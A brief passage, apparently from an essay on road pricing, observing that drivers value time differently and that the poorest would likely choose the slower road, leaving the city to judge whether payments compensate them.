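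But real drivers put different prices on half an hour. The poorest would probably take the slow road every morning, and the city would have to decide whether the payment compensated them enough.
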